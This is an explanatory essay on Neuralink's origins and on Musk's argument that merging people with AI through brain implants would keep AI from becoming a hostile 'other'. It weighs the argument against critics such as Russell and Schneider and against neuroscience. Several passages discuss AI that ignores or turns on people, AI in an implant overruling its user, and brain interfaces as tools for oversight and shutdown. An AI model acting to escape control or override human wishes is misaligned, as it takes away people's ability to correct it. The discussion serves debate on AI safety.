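Musk's word "symbiote" comes from biology, where examples of very unequal partnerships are not especially encouraging. Mohseni gives the example of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They have survived inside their hosts, but most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, so the host is in control. A union between a person and an AI could be stable in the same way and still leave the AI in control.

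One weakness of the model is that it assumes AI needs people less and less as it improves, when new kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing. Mohseni also attributes to Barnett the more hopeful view that an AI with no need for people has less reason to harm them, but neither point has much to do with implants.

### The better case for brain interfaces

Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, discusses merging in a chapter on the quick fixes that people suggest when they first hear about the control problem. He calls Musk's version a "defensive strategy". He is fairly open-minded about the engineering. Nobody knows how the brain implements higher thought, so nobody knows where to connect a device, but the brain might learn to use one largely on its own, as it does with a cochlear implant or a robot arm. He objects to the kind of future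 this would be. If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

That is a good reason to look for something better first, but it is a weak reply to Musk's claim that he had looked and found nothing. Russell's remarks on human-AI teams, a page earlier, weaken Musk's case more. A team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so talk of teams highlights the alignment problem, and "highlighting the problem is not the same as solving it". He regards a merger as teamwork taken to its extreme, so the same point applies.

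Brain interfaces may be more useful to AI safety as instruments for measuring what people want. Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. But behaviour is unreliable evidence of preferences, because people misclick, give in to temptation, and say they like things they don't. A brain recording might show that someone who gave an answer a thumbs-up was also uneasy about it.

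*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* includes a similar proposal, in which researchers would collect many brain recordings, label them with the values and traits that go with each brain state, and train a model to recognise those values and take them into account. niplav suggests other approaches. A person with a BCI could rate possible outcomes for an AI to aim at, or follow its reasoning in real time and object when it starts to go wrong. People might even take over the part of a system that makes long-term plans, if dangerous aims are most likely to appear there.

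These ideas are more precise than "merging", and some need only a device that reads from the brain. But someone would have to distinguish signals of unease from signals of physical discomfort, and asking people more careful questions might be nearly as informative and much cheaper. A reply in *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that it is bad to give an unaligned AI access to one's neural state, and adds that "merging" with AI is under-defined. An AI can also describe what people value without acting on it, so better data helps a system like Russell's, which already aims to satisfy human preferences, but does not give that aim to a system that lacks it.

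Implants could instead make people clever enough to solve the control problem by ordinary research, but they would also help the people who are making AI more powerful. niplav thinks BCIs could be pivotal if a company with a strong lead supplied them only to organisations working on alignment. That may well be the most plausible route from implants to safer AI, and it is the opposite of Musk's plan, in which anyone who wants the link can have it.

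Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, defend something closer to Musk's view. They argue that AI already takes part in human thinking by shaping what people notice and how they frame a choice, so it makes little sense to treat it only as an outside agent to be restrained. They want people and AI to regulate each other within one joint system, where people set the goals and make the value judgements while AI supplies large-scale computation. They acknowledge risks, including loss of skill and "cognitive surrender", the habit of letting the machine decide.

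Much of this is sensible as an account of how people should work with today's AI, but it is less convincing as a replacement for outside control. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest two measures of how closely a person and an AI are joined. The first is the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one can learn about either party's decisions from the other's. This measure is symmetric, so it is equally high whether the AI does what the person decides or the person does what the AI suggests. The second, how often people depart from the AI's suggestions, is at least relevant to who is in charge. But the division of labour they describe holds only if the AI leaves the goals to the human, which is what a solution to the control problem would have to ensure.

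After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav valued BCI research as a contribution to alignment perhaps 1.5 times as much as before, but still expected more from other work, such as learning to interpret what goes on inside AI systems. It bothered niplav most that nobody seemed to have written down how merging with AI was supposed to make it safe, although Musk had founded a company on the idea.

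## 2016 to March 2017: founding the company and what its scientists wanted

When Y Combinator published Musk's interview with Altman, Neuralink already existed, and Altman had helped to staff it. Wikipedia's *Neuralink* gives the founding date as 21 June 2016, just under three weeks after the Code Conference, but the plan was older. Max Hodak, who became the company's president, says in Y Combinator's podcast interview *How To Build The Future* (2026) that Altman emailed him one night in early 2016 with the subject line "crazy question". Altman wrote that Musk was starting a brain-computer interface company and asked who should run it. Hodak first thought of recommending some friends at MIT, but about an hour later he wrote back to ask about the job himself.

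According to Hodak, Musk had already come up with the idea and the name. Hodak was speaking ten years later, but if he has the date right, Musk was being coy when he told the Code Conference audience, "I'm not saying I will."

Musk did not yet have a device in mind. Through the second half of 2016, a changing group met about one evening a week. Hodak knew several of them from Duke University, where he had worked in a laboratory that connected monkeys' brains to computers. The plan was to find the smartest people available, give them enough money and let them work out what to build. They eventually agreed on thin, flexible polymer threads carrying electrodes. Musk told Urban that he had met more than 1,000 people to put the team together, according to Wait But Why. Even if he began in January 2016, he would have had to meet more than two people every day while running two other companies,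 so the number is probably a rough estimate.

Musk made the major decisions, though he was not formally in charge. The company's 2016 registration named Jared Birchall, the manager of Musk's family office, as chief executive, chief financial officer and president, according to the Fortune article *Neuralink's leader suddenly departed last year* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022). Hodak, who was 28 and ran the company day to day, also had the title of president. Urban called Musk the CEO in April 2017. In September 2018, the company's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Musk had "no executive or management role". They wanted to exempt Neuralink from a settlement over his tweets about Tesla.

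By July 2019 Neuralink had raised $158 million, $100 million of it from Musk, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Altman later invested too.

### Dubai and the leak

Musk continued to make the case in public without linking it to a company. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, he predicted that biological and digital intelligence would merge more closely over time, and said that this was mostly a matter of bandwidth. He said a fast interface to the brain might solve both the control problem and the "usefulness problem", the worry that machines will leave people with nothing worthwhile to do.

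The word "might" made this claim weaker than what Musk had told Altman five months earlier. His concern that people would stop being useful was also separate from the fear of rogue AI, since even a perfectly obedient AI could put everyone out of work. Someone who thought that fear was nonsense could still have accepted this part of the argument.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on Neuralink on 27 March 2017, citing anonymous sources. According to IBTimes UK's *Neuralink* (2017), these insiders said the company would start with brain diseases such as epilepsy and major depression. If that proved safe, they said, it might move on to something like cosmetic surgery for the brain, with customers paying for better mental performance. Later it could help people keep up with computers.

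Musk confirmed the story within hours, in a tweet dated 28 March. He promised a long piece on Wait But Why in about a week and added, "Difficult to dedicate the time, but existential risk is too high not to." He did not mention epilepsy. Within about a day, the public had heard insiders describe AI as a possible later stage of a medical business and Musk give it as his reason for spending any time on the business. Both accounts can be true, because a company needs something to sell while it works towards its founder's larger aim.

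Gizmodo (2017) noted that Neuralink had registered as a "medical research" firm. This is weak evidence about motive, because anyone who wants to put electrodes into people has to begin with medical research, whatever their later goals.

The same article contains an early objection to the AI rationale. A person whose brain is thousands of times more capable than anyone else's might be insane, or might regard other people much as people regard bacteria. Creating such people to guard against superintelligence would therefore recreate "the exact problem we're trying to solve". The objection is strong against a plan to enhance a few people enormously, but weaker against Musk's plan to give everyone the same enhancement, though that plan has the problems with attack and defence already described. Gizmodo also wrote that enhanced brains could well arrive before superintelligent AI, because engineers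 could modify a working brain while AI researchers had to start from scratch. AI has since improved far faster than brain implants.

### What the scientists wanted

Musk had eight scientific co-founders. The table gives their backgrounds, taken mostly from Wait But Why, and what they were doing by January 2022, when Fortune published an investigation of the company.

| Co-founder | Before Neuralink | By January 2022 |
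|---|---|---|
| Max Hodak | BCI research at Duke; founded a company that ran laboratory experiments by robot | Left in 2021; co-founded Science Corporation, a BCI company |
| Flip Sabes | Led a BCI laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco | Led Starfish, a BCI company |
| Tim Gardner | Studied birdsong at Boston University with brain implants in birds | Had left |
| Tim Hanson | Engineer and former Duke graduate student; proposed "sewing" threads into the brain | Left in 2018; a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus |
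| Vanessa Tolosa | Made implant materials that the body tolerates | Worked on hardware at Meta |
| DJ Seo | Designed "neural dust", tiny ultrasound sensors for the brain | Still at Neuralink |
| Paul Merolla | Lead designer of a brain-inspired computer chip at IBM | Still at Neuralink |
| Ben Rapoport | Neurosurgeon | Co-founded Precision Neuroscience, which works on less invasive implants |

Almost all of the scientists had been building devices for the brain, or chips modelled on it, before Musk became involved, so the chance to do the same work faster at a well-funded company was reason enough to join. Sabes and Gardner gave up tenured posts to do so, which shows how promising they thought the company was but not why the work mattered to them.

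"Each of the cofounders wanted something different," Hanson told Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*. He and one other leaned towards basic science, while others wanted to treat disease. Hodak thought treatment was important but wanted a device with broad appeal. Musk saw medicine as part of the work and a device for able-bodied people as the larger goal. In this description, only Musk was there because of AI. The description is second-hand for everyone but Hanson, and it comes from an article about quarrels inside the company, which probably emphasizes the cofounders' differences.

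The scientists' comments to Urban in 2017 suggest the same. Sabes was puzzled that Americans found brain implants so alarming, since "we already have chips in the brain" for Parkinson's disease and deafness. Otherwise, he and Rapoport discussed whether the device could be built. Urban also reported that people in the field rarely shared Musk's urgency about AI.

Hodak has since said the most about the AI argument. In the Y Combinator interview he called it "the genuine motivating factor" for Musk, who he said had seen what was coming in AI earlier and more clearly than most people. In his account, Musk concluded that AI could not be allowed to develop separately from humanity, and wanted to upgrade people so that they would not get left behind. Hodak then defended the worry himself, saying that humans dominate the planet and keep their closest living relatives in glass boxes to save them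 from extinction, so there is some precedent for the idea that greater intelligence is dangerous.

Hodak is a fairly good witness. He was at Neuralink from the start, and by 2026 he was running a rival company, so he had no obvious need to flatter his old employer. He left in 2021, apparently not by choice, but he still admires Musk and recommends working for someone like him. He can only know what Musk said and did in front of him.

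Hodak's own reasons seem to have been different. He had wanted to work on brain interfaces since college and had been doing so since 2008. When an interviewer asked him directly about merging with AI in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he talked about the problem of how billions of neurons produce a single experience. He thought solving it might let people add a "third hemisphere" to their brains. He then discussed restoring sight and living longer, and did not mention any danger from AI. When Nuwer asked him in June 2026 what made him optimistic, he named artificial intelligence (*Max Hodak*, 2026). He also finds it hard to imagine healthy 30-year-olds getting implants soon, because the surgery is so serious, and expects the devices to spread among people who become patients as they age. That schedule would presumably worry someone who was counting on implants to protect humanity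 from AI.

So Hodak finds Musk's argument respectable but hasn't built his career on it. The same may be true of several of the others, including Seo and Merolla, who stayed. Nearly all the work that most of the departed founders chose next was in brain devices or other hardware, but that doesn't settle the question, because people tend to keep doing what they were trained to do.

### Was fear of AI Musk's real reason?

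Musk's fear of AI was real, and he acted on it in private as well as in public. According to Isaacson in Time, Google set up a "safety council" after it bought DeepMind, but Musk decided it was worthless after its only meeting, held at SpaceX. He began to hold his own dinners on how to counter Google and make AI safer. In November 2015 Musk wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief", even if that did some harm to SpaceX and Tesla. Field summarises the email, a court exhibit, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. The email was about OpenAI, but Musk's distressed email about DeepMind dates from February 2016, roughly when Altman was asking Hodak who should run a brain-implant company.

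The trial produced little evidence about Neuralink's purpose. Musk testified that the goal was AI safety, but he did so ten years after the fact, in a lawsuit where it helped him to appear always to have put safety first. None of the exhibits in Field's list, which runs to 30 April 2026, explains why he founded the company. The closest is an email he sent to his Neuralink associates in December 2016. He worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and he wondered whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because "sense of urgency is not as high". (Neuralink is for-profit, as he confirmed on the stand, according to Fortune (2026).) He wrote the email three months before the public had heard of Neuralink and was not trying to impress an audience, and it shows that the race with DeepMind was on his mind when he talked to the people building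 the implant. He did not say in it what he thought the implant would do about that race.

Other emails from the same collection fit the AI rationale less well. In January 2018 Musk warned that everyone except Google was heading for irrelevance in AI. "The only paths I can think of", he wrote, were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla. That November he told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, that he was trying to build a counterweight to Google through Tesla. He praised Neuralink's progress in the same exchange, according to *Here’s how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up in the Musk*, but didn't present it as part of that counterweight. This is natural, since he was discussing who could compete with Google at building AI, and Neuralink makes implants. Still, he had told Altman that spreading AI and building the interface belonged together,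 and his plans in these emails covered only the first.

In an October 2017 email, Musk also told Rapoport that he had "no problem" with Neuralink recruiting people from OpenAI. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Musk testified that, as far as he knew, Neuralink had not poached anyone. His negotiations over control of OpenAI had broken down a month before the email, so he may have stopped thinking of OpenAI as being on his side.

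#### Recruiting, publicity and a liking for cyborgs

Musk knew that a grand mission attracts staff. While drafting OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, he told Altman that the announcement's "whole point" was to attract top talent, and he admitted in the draft that the pay would be low compared with other offers. He also wanted Neuralink's team to believe in its long-term mission. But a warning about AI would have been an odd way to recruit neuroscientists who mostly did not share the worry and already wanted to build implants. It might have worked better on the chip designers and software engineers he also needed.

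Publicity more plausibly explains how Musk talked about the company than why he founded it. Fear of AI got him headlines such as *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (Shen, 2017). He had briefed Urban before the leak, so he was planning to attract attention. But by then he had kept the company quiet for nine months, and its website had only a logo and an email address for job seekers. Apart from a recruiting event in 2019, the company stayed mostly out of sight until August 2020. The attention did help the field raise money. Investors put $531 million into brain-computing start-ups in 2021, nearly four times the amount in 2020, and the head of one rival firm told Kahn and Vanian that he could not have raised money as he did if Musk had not normalized the field.

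An ordinary interest in the technology is harder to rule out. At Stanford in 2015, Musk had been excited about brain interfaces without tying them to AI risk. Bryan Johnson had started the brain-interface firm Kernel, and Facebook was advertising for BCI engineers in early 2017, so a technology executive could want to build a brain interface without fearing extinction. But Hodak remembers that Musk arrived with a purpose and no particular device, which suggests he was trying to solve a problem more than pursuing a technology he liked. Most likely, fear of AI made the project urgent, while his interest in the technology and in Banks's novels helps explain why he chose an implant.

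His spending fits this reading, but he received ownership for his $100 million, so it is weaker evidence of concern for humanity than his donations to OpenAI, which brought him no shares. His use of time fits less well. He had tweeted that existential risk was too high not to make the time, but former employees told Kahn and Vanian that he came to the office about once a week at first and later about twice a quarter, often for only a few hours. He pushed hard for speed, and one former member of the technical staff recalled him still being dissatisfied when the team was moving faster than anyone had before. Someone who believed the implant had to arrive before superintelligence would behave this way, but Musk also sets impossible deadlines for cars and rockets.

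## April 2017: the Wait But Why essay

In late March 2017, Musk told his Twitter followers to expect a long explanation of Neuralink in about a week. Wait But Why published Urban's essay a little over three weeks later, on 20 April. It had stick-figure drawings and, by Urban's count, 38,000 words. Neuralink had told the public almost nothing about itself, so the essay served as the company's explanation of its purpose.

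Most of Urban's essay is not about AI. The writer Doug Hill, in a long, critical review on his blog, The Question Concerning Technology, counted 32,000 words before Urban explained why Musk thought an implant could counter the threat from AI. That explanation comes in the last of the essay's six parts and is the fullest version of the argument Musk had given by then.

### What Urban's access was worth

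Urban had written very long, admiring pieces about Tesla and SpaceX at Musk's invitation. Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, then offered him the same access to Neuralink. Urban described the terms to the critic Virginia Heffernan in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*. He took no money and signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement. He met several times with Musk and seven of the founding team, and could ask them anything. In return, the company read his draft before publication to catch errors and trade secrets. According to Urban, nobody there asked him to soften a criticism.

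He also told Heffernan that if he had planned to be really critical of Neuralink, "I probably just wouldn't have written about it." He liked Musk's companies and wrote only about companies he liked, so Musk had no need to censor him. That choice of subjects probably affected the essay more than the company's reading of the draft did.

The essay is a good source for what Musk thought, because his own people checked it. It is a poor source for whether he was right, because although Urban consulted about a dozen neuroscientists, the only person he quotes at length on the AI argument is Musk. Urban also describes OpenAI as a laboratory that publishes its breakthroughs for anyone to use, although Musk had privately agreed more than a year earlier that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. Urban presumably did not know this, and his readers had no way to find out.

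### The first five parts

Urban begins with the jellyfish, which had the first nervous system, and works up to language, which let people pass on what they had learned. Knowledge built up over generations until humanity behaved like a single organism, which Urban calls the Human Colossus. In his account, its one motive is to create value, so it keeps inventing things. It has handed the work of arms, legs and memory to machines, and is now trying to hand over thinking.

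Part 2 describes the brain, and Part 3 surveys existing brain-computer interfaces. Part 4 introduces Neuralink's team and what Urban considers the two largest obstacles, low bandwidth and the need to open the skull. In Part 5, he imagines life with a whole-brain interface, or "wizard hat". A hiker could let her husband see the view through her eyes, and a surgeon could feel a robotic scalpel as an eleventh finger.

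In a passage in Part 5 that matters for the AI argument, Urban and the novelist Ramez Naam sorted the ways a brain might draw on information in the cloud into four levels. At level 1, a person wants a fact and the answer appears as text in the mind's eye. At level 2, the person simply knows it a second later, without reading anything. At level 3, they can't tell whether the fact came from the cloud or from their own memory. At level 4, they could download *Moby-Dick* and have opinions about its themes, as if they had read it. Naam thought level 4 would take a very long time, if it ever came.

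### How Musk starts companies

Urban also offers a theory of Musk's companies, which helps explain how a medical business could have a non-medical purpose. According to Wait But Why, Musk starts from a change that he thinks would improve humanity's chances and works backwards. Big changes come fastest when a whole industry works on them, and industries work on what pays. Sometimes an industry lacks only one engineering breakthrough, so Musk founds a company that sells something to support itself while it looks for that breakthrough. If it succeeds, competitors quickly enter the industry and do most of the remaining work.

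Urban's example is Tesla. When it released its first car, no major carmaker had an electric model, and nine years later almost all of them did. At SpaceX, the planned breakthrough was a rocket that could land, which would cut the cost of space travel by about 99 per cent and make it worthwhile for other businesses to go to Mars.

Neuralink's business was medical devices. Musk hoped to sell one for severe brain injuries, such as those from strokes, in about four years. Bandwidth had to grow much faster, but nobody yet knew what breakthrough would make that happen. The goal was a whole-brain interface, which was meant to make the future with AI safer.

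The comparison with Tesla has an important flaw. An electric car that replaces a petrol car reduces emissions a little, whoever built it and for whatever reason. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is valuable, but it doesn't protect anyone from AI. On Musk's account, that protection arrives only when the interface is good enough for people to merge with AI and a great many people have one. A rival firm could be very successful selling medical implants without ever coming near that point.

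Urban's theory also implies that AI will attract money, since he thinks people are building it for the same reason they built cars and computers. Musk would have to make brain implants appealing enough to overtake an AI industry that was already ahead and at least as attractive to investors.

### "Of the people, by the people, for the people"

Part 6 starts with the power that intelligence gives humans over other animals. Urban points out that people harm animals mostly because the animals are in the way, not out of hatred. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the animals' position.

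Musk thought AI was advancing quickly. He cited AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one and a year later was beating the best players every time. He said Go has more "degrees of freedom" than chess, and video games such as Dota 2 have far more than Go. He said AI could not yet win at those video games but eventually would, "and then there's reality". Asked why he had not gone into genetics instead of brain implants, he said a human takes 20 years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time."

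Musk had also given up on preventing superintelligence because his warnings had no effect. Urban agrees that people will build it whatever anyone says, so the remaining question is who it should belong to.

Musk's answer was everyone, for much the same reason that he favoured democracy. He conceded that a wise philosopher-king would be fine, but said that most dictators "tend to be quite horrible". In a democracy, people accept some mediocrity to avoid the worst rulers. Musk regarded AI as the ultimate form of power, so he wanted to take the same precaution with it. Urban writes, in Abraham Lincoln's words, that AI should be "of the people, by the people, for the people".

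Urban assigns "by" and "for" to OpenAI. He compares advanced AI to a magic wand that would let its first owner stop anyone else from making one. If the pioneers work in secret, one of them may finish long before the rest, with a wand made for their own purposes. If a laboratory publishes everything it learns, thousands of people will be close to finishing their own wands, made for many different purposes, when the first one appears. Urban admits that publication also helps bad people, which he calls "a serious concern". Musk used Superman to make the argument, saying it is fine if everyone comes from Krypton, but not if only one person does and he has Hitler's personality.

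"Of" is the hard one, because Urban doubts that a machine that thinks better than any human would belong to people the way cars and computers do. If the machine has aims of its own, it isn't an extension of people, however many of them helped to build it. He writes that people then become part of "everyone else", as animals are now. In Musk's view, this leaves only one good option, which Urban states as "To be AI."

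Dividing the work like this makes Musk's plan easier to follow than it was in the interview with Altman. OpenAI would deal with monopoly, and Neuralink would deal with AI that nobody controls. But Lincoln's phrase fits Neuralink's role less well than OpenAI's. Citizens can check a democratic government by voting it out or taking it to court, while Urban doesn't describe anything a person could do if the AI in their head began to overrule them.

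He also goes very quickly from "people may not be able to control AI" to "people must become AI". The obvious alternative is to build AI whose goals match people's. Musk came close to raising this when he asked Urban how anyone could ensure that separate AIs "don't have optimization functions that are contrary to the best interests of humanity". (An optimization function is the goal a system is built to pursue.) Alignment researchers treat that question as a research programme, but Musk seems to have asked it rhetorically, as though the lack of a ready answer were enough reason to choose implants.

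### Two meanings of "digital tertiary layer"

Musk said people would gain a "digital tertiary layer", a phrase that Urban explains has two meanings. In the first, physical sense, the layer is the implant itself, an array of electrodes that joins the limbic system and the cortex as a new part of the brain. It does what a phone already does, but faster and from inside the head.

The second meaning concerns what flows through the electrodes. Urban writes that the wearer would notice an AI rather than the electrodes, just as people experience their thoughts rather than the tissue of their cortex. The AI would run in the cloud, be customised for the wearer, and be as present in their mind as their urges and their reasoning. When it solved a problem, they would think "Aha! I got it", and when it disagreed with one of their plans, they would feel in two minds.

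Musk's best-known argument is that people are already cyborgs because they rely on phones. If so, an implant upgrades something familiar and is hard to object to in principle. This supports only the first meaning of the layer, a faster phone, because nobody experiences information from their phone as their own opinion. A reader who has accepted that meaning in Part 5 then finds the same words used in Part 6 for a superintelligent part of the self.

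The second meaning also requires far better technology. To think "I got it" about a solution, a person has to understand the solution. An answer that merely turns up in someone's head, as at levels 2 and 3, is more like a hunch that happens to be reliable. Real understanding is level 4, the one that Naam thought might never come. Yet Musk told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence "too far" before they could merge with it, so on his own plan the hardest kind of interface has to be ready first or nearly so. (Elsewhere he estimated that people without disabilities could be using some kind of implant in 8 to 10 years.)

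### Why an AI that is "other" might turn on people

The essay's central claim is Musk's argument to Urban that an AI is more likely "to turn on us" the more it stands apart from people as something "other". With tight symbiosis, he said, the AI would not be other, because "it would be you".

This was a different emphasis from September 2016, when Musk told Altman that he worried first about people, such as a dictator who steals an AI, and that he did not expect an AI to develop a will of its own right away. Musk named both dangers to Urban, but Urban writes that monopoly "may pale in comparison" with AI that nobody can control, and that the latter is what keeps Musk up at night. The ranking is in Urban's words, but Musk's own summary supports it. On 23 April, three days after the essay came out, he tweeted, "That is the aspiration: to avoid AI becoming other." Shen reported the tweet as a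 plan to ward off Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

So in seven months Musk had changed the main danger he cited but not the remedy. He had worried about both dangers for years, and one device might help with both, so he wasn't necessarily looking for reasons to build an implant. But the new emphasis made the weakness in his claim to Altman matter more, because giving everyone a link does nothing about an AI that doesn't serve the person connected to it.

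Even Urban had trouble separating the two dangers. When Heffernan asked him for the short version, he began with the danger of building something more intelligent than people. But he then repeated the argument against monopoly, saying that if everyone is AI, nobody can "get control over all the AI in the world", and that a billion Supermen would check and balance one another.

Musk gave Urban two reasons why a separate AI would be dangerous. The first was speed. If people are too slow to talk to, he said, the AI is "just going to go by itself". This would explain why an AI might ignore people, which could be harmful in itself, as Urban's remarks about animals suggest. The second was that a separate AI may have goals that conflict with human interests. But the harm there comes from the conflict, and separateness doesn't always bring conflict. A chess program, for example, is separate from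 its opponent but poses no danger to them. Being part of something doesn't prevent conflict either, since cancer cells harm the patient they are part of.

Two parts of the same system tend to have aligned interests when they share a fate, since neither can do well if the other dies. Urban's description rules out a shared fate, because the AI he has in mind runs in the cloud. It would sit on a company's servers and could keep running after its user died or the connection failed, so in that sense it would still be "other", however close it felt.

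Merging would also leave out any AI that wasn't attached to a person. If a laboratory or an army ran one, it would be as separate as the AI Musk feared, and the merged people would have to defend themselves against it. They might succeed, since Urban expects them to be much better at this than people are now, because they would think with AI and understand it from the inside. But then their strength would be protecting them, and the argument would no longer depend on the claim that AI has stopped being "other."

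### Could the AI be the person?

Urban admits that he struggled with the idea of being AI. He kept picturing something more familiar, such as an AI whose voice he could hear in his head. One night, as he reread Musk's quotes, "it suddenly clicked", and he understood that the AI would simply be him. The next day he tried to explain this to a friend, confused them both and no longer understood it himself. He compares the experience to the rare moments when it seems intuitive that time slows down for fast-moving objects. He ended up wavering between believing Musk and taking his word for it, partly because he thought Musk knew how to colonise Mars.

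The comparison with relativity is less helpful than it seems, because a physicist who loses the intuition still has the equations and can check them against real clocks. Urban had nothing similar to rely on when he could no longer grasp the idea that "the AI is me". Musk's success with rockets was a reason to listen to him about engineering, but not about what makes something part of a person.

Musk told Urban that the layer could be one that "feels like it's part of you", and in the next sentence he said "it's you". But Urban describes in Part 5 how a preference could feel like one's own when it is really someone else's. A hacker who broke into someone's implant might change their vote, he writes, and the victim would feel strongly about the candidate without ever knowing what had happened. If that is possible, feeling that an AI's contributions are one's own thoughts is no evidence that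 they are.

#### Schneider's objection

The philosopher Susan Schneider has asked whether a person would survive merging with AI. In *The Future of the Mind* (January 2019), she discusses the idea that people must merge with AI to keep up with it or to avoid succumbing to a hostile superintelligence, and lists it among current misunderstandings about the mind. She imagines someone who buys a chip to improve their memory, adds another years later to connect to the internet, and then keeps adding more. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. Each chip is meant to improve the person's life, but if the changes go far enough, that person may no longer exist to benefit.

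That August she wrote in the Financial Times that a project like Musk's could amount to "suicide for the human mind", a phrase that Futurism's *Scientist* repeated. She isn't against enhancement in general. In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, John Horgan, who interviewed her, notes that she describes herself as a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to go beyond human limits. She also doesn't think that a few chips would do much harm. Her difficulty is where to draw the line, a problem she credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. TNW (2019) quotes her as asking whether it falls at 15 per cent of the brain replaced or at 75, and saying that any choice "seems arbitrary".

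Philosophers who accept gradual change reply that a person is a pattern of memories, character and ways of thinking, and survives as long as each stage of the pattern grows out of the one before. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Schneider attributes a version of this view to Bostrom and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil points out that even neurons replace all their molecules within about a month, and compares himself to the pattern water makes rushing past rocks. If a complete change of material doesn't end a person, a few electrodes shouldn't either. The missing line is not much of a problem for this view, because a child also becomes an adult on no particular day and is still the same person.

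Schneider answers with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured, but he gets up in the same body and still has the tumour. He and the android now share the same pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having the right pattern is not enough to make someone the same person. One could add that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time, but then the android would only be a replacement and the procedure would not have helped Jake.

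This is a strong argument against uploading a mind to a computer, but it hardly applies to Musk's plan, which leaves the brain in place and doesn't copy it. By Schneider's own test, someone who gets an implant has followed an unbroken path. Her other worry, that chips might be unable to support consciousness, applies mainly to chips that replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, whereas Musk wanted to add a layer.

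A more serious worry for Neuralink is dilution. Suppose that the human and AI parts of a merged mind start out equal, and that the AI part doubles every year while the human part stays the same. After ten years the human part makes up 1/1,025 of the whole. It hasn't lost a single memory, so on the pattern view the person may well have survived. But if anyone asked what the merged mind thought about something, the answer would come almost entirely from the AI. (The sizes are invented, and thinking may not add up so neatly. The proportion shrinks on any numbers if only one side grows.)

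Musk needs the person to survive and the AI to be part of that person, and it is hard to find a theory that allows both. If people are their bodies and brains, someone with an implant easily survives, but an AI on a distant server is not part of them. On the pattern view, the AI can be part of the person, but it dilutes them. Schneider also mentions philosophers who think the self is an illusion. They need not worry about surviving a merger, and some of them might welcome a superintelligent successor. Larry Page had expressed a similar view to Musk at the birthday party, and Musk had been appalled.

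### The layered picture of the brain

Musk thought a merger would go well mainly because one had happened before. The AI would have a relationship to the cortex "analogous to the relationship your cortex has with your limbic system". Urban explains the history in Parts 1 and 2, using the neurologist Paul MacLean's scheme, in which reptiles had a basic brain for survival, mammals added a limbic system for emotion, and a cortex for thinking grew on top of that. Urban draws the layers as characters in a cockpit, where the cortex arrives as an infant and grows up to take charge.

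*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) says that this account, in which newer brain structures were added over older ones, "has long been discredited among neurobiologists", although psychology textbooks still repeat it. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) explains that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions. It compares this to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with altered proportions rather than a new organ added on top of one.

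The division of labour is also wrong. Emotional responses involve the cortex and the brainstem as well as the amygdala, which Urban places in the limbic system. The hippocampus, which he also places there, deals largely with memory. Steffen and colleagues add that the term "limbic system" is going out of use for reasons like these. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* cites earlier findings that emotion contributes to abilities the old view would assign to the cortex alone, such as social decision-making and working out what other people are thinking.

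Musk was speaking loosely to a popular writer, and it was reasonable to simplify the brain for that purpose. But he used the three-layer picture as a precedent for AI, so it has to be roughly true. If the cortex had been added to an older brain and the two had worked well together, that would be some reason to hope that AI could work well with the brain too. In fact, the parts evolved together and have always depended on one another. The neuroscientist Tamnes told Science Norway that people should drop the three layers even as a metaphor, and suggested an orchestra instead. Musk could make his point without the anatomy by saying that people have both urges and reason and mostly manage to live with them. That is true, but it doesn't show that two minds with separate origins can be joined and get along.

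The precedent would not be very comforting even if it were sound. Urban writes that the "you" people have in mind when they think of themselves is "really mainly your cortex", which in his story is the newest layer. If the pattern repeated, the self would move into the AI, and everything people now call themselves would be in the position of the limbic system. Urban thinks that controlling one's limbic system is close to the definition of maturity. He also reports a proposal by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf for resolving the conflict between appetite and good sense, in which an implant supplies the pleasure of chocolate cake while the body receives something healthier. An AI that satisfied the cortex with similar imitations could keep people happy without giving them anything they had asked for.

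### How people received the essay

Urban's readers loved the essay. Hill, who did not share their enthusiasm, found dozens of comments on the site calling it, for example, "a masterpiece" and "mind-bending". Some press coverage was also favorable, including iMore's *Our iPhone addiction has turned us all into cyborgs*, which took its headline from Musk's point about phones. In 2020, the blog New Savanna still recommended the essay as an introduction to the brain, but said it "gets a bit wonky" at the whole-brain interface, which it advised readers to treat as science fiction.

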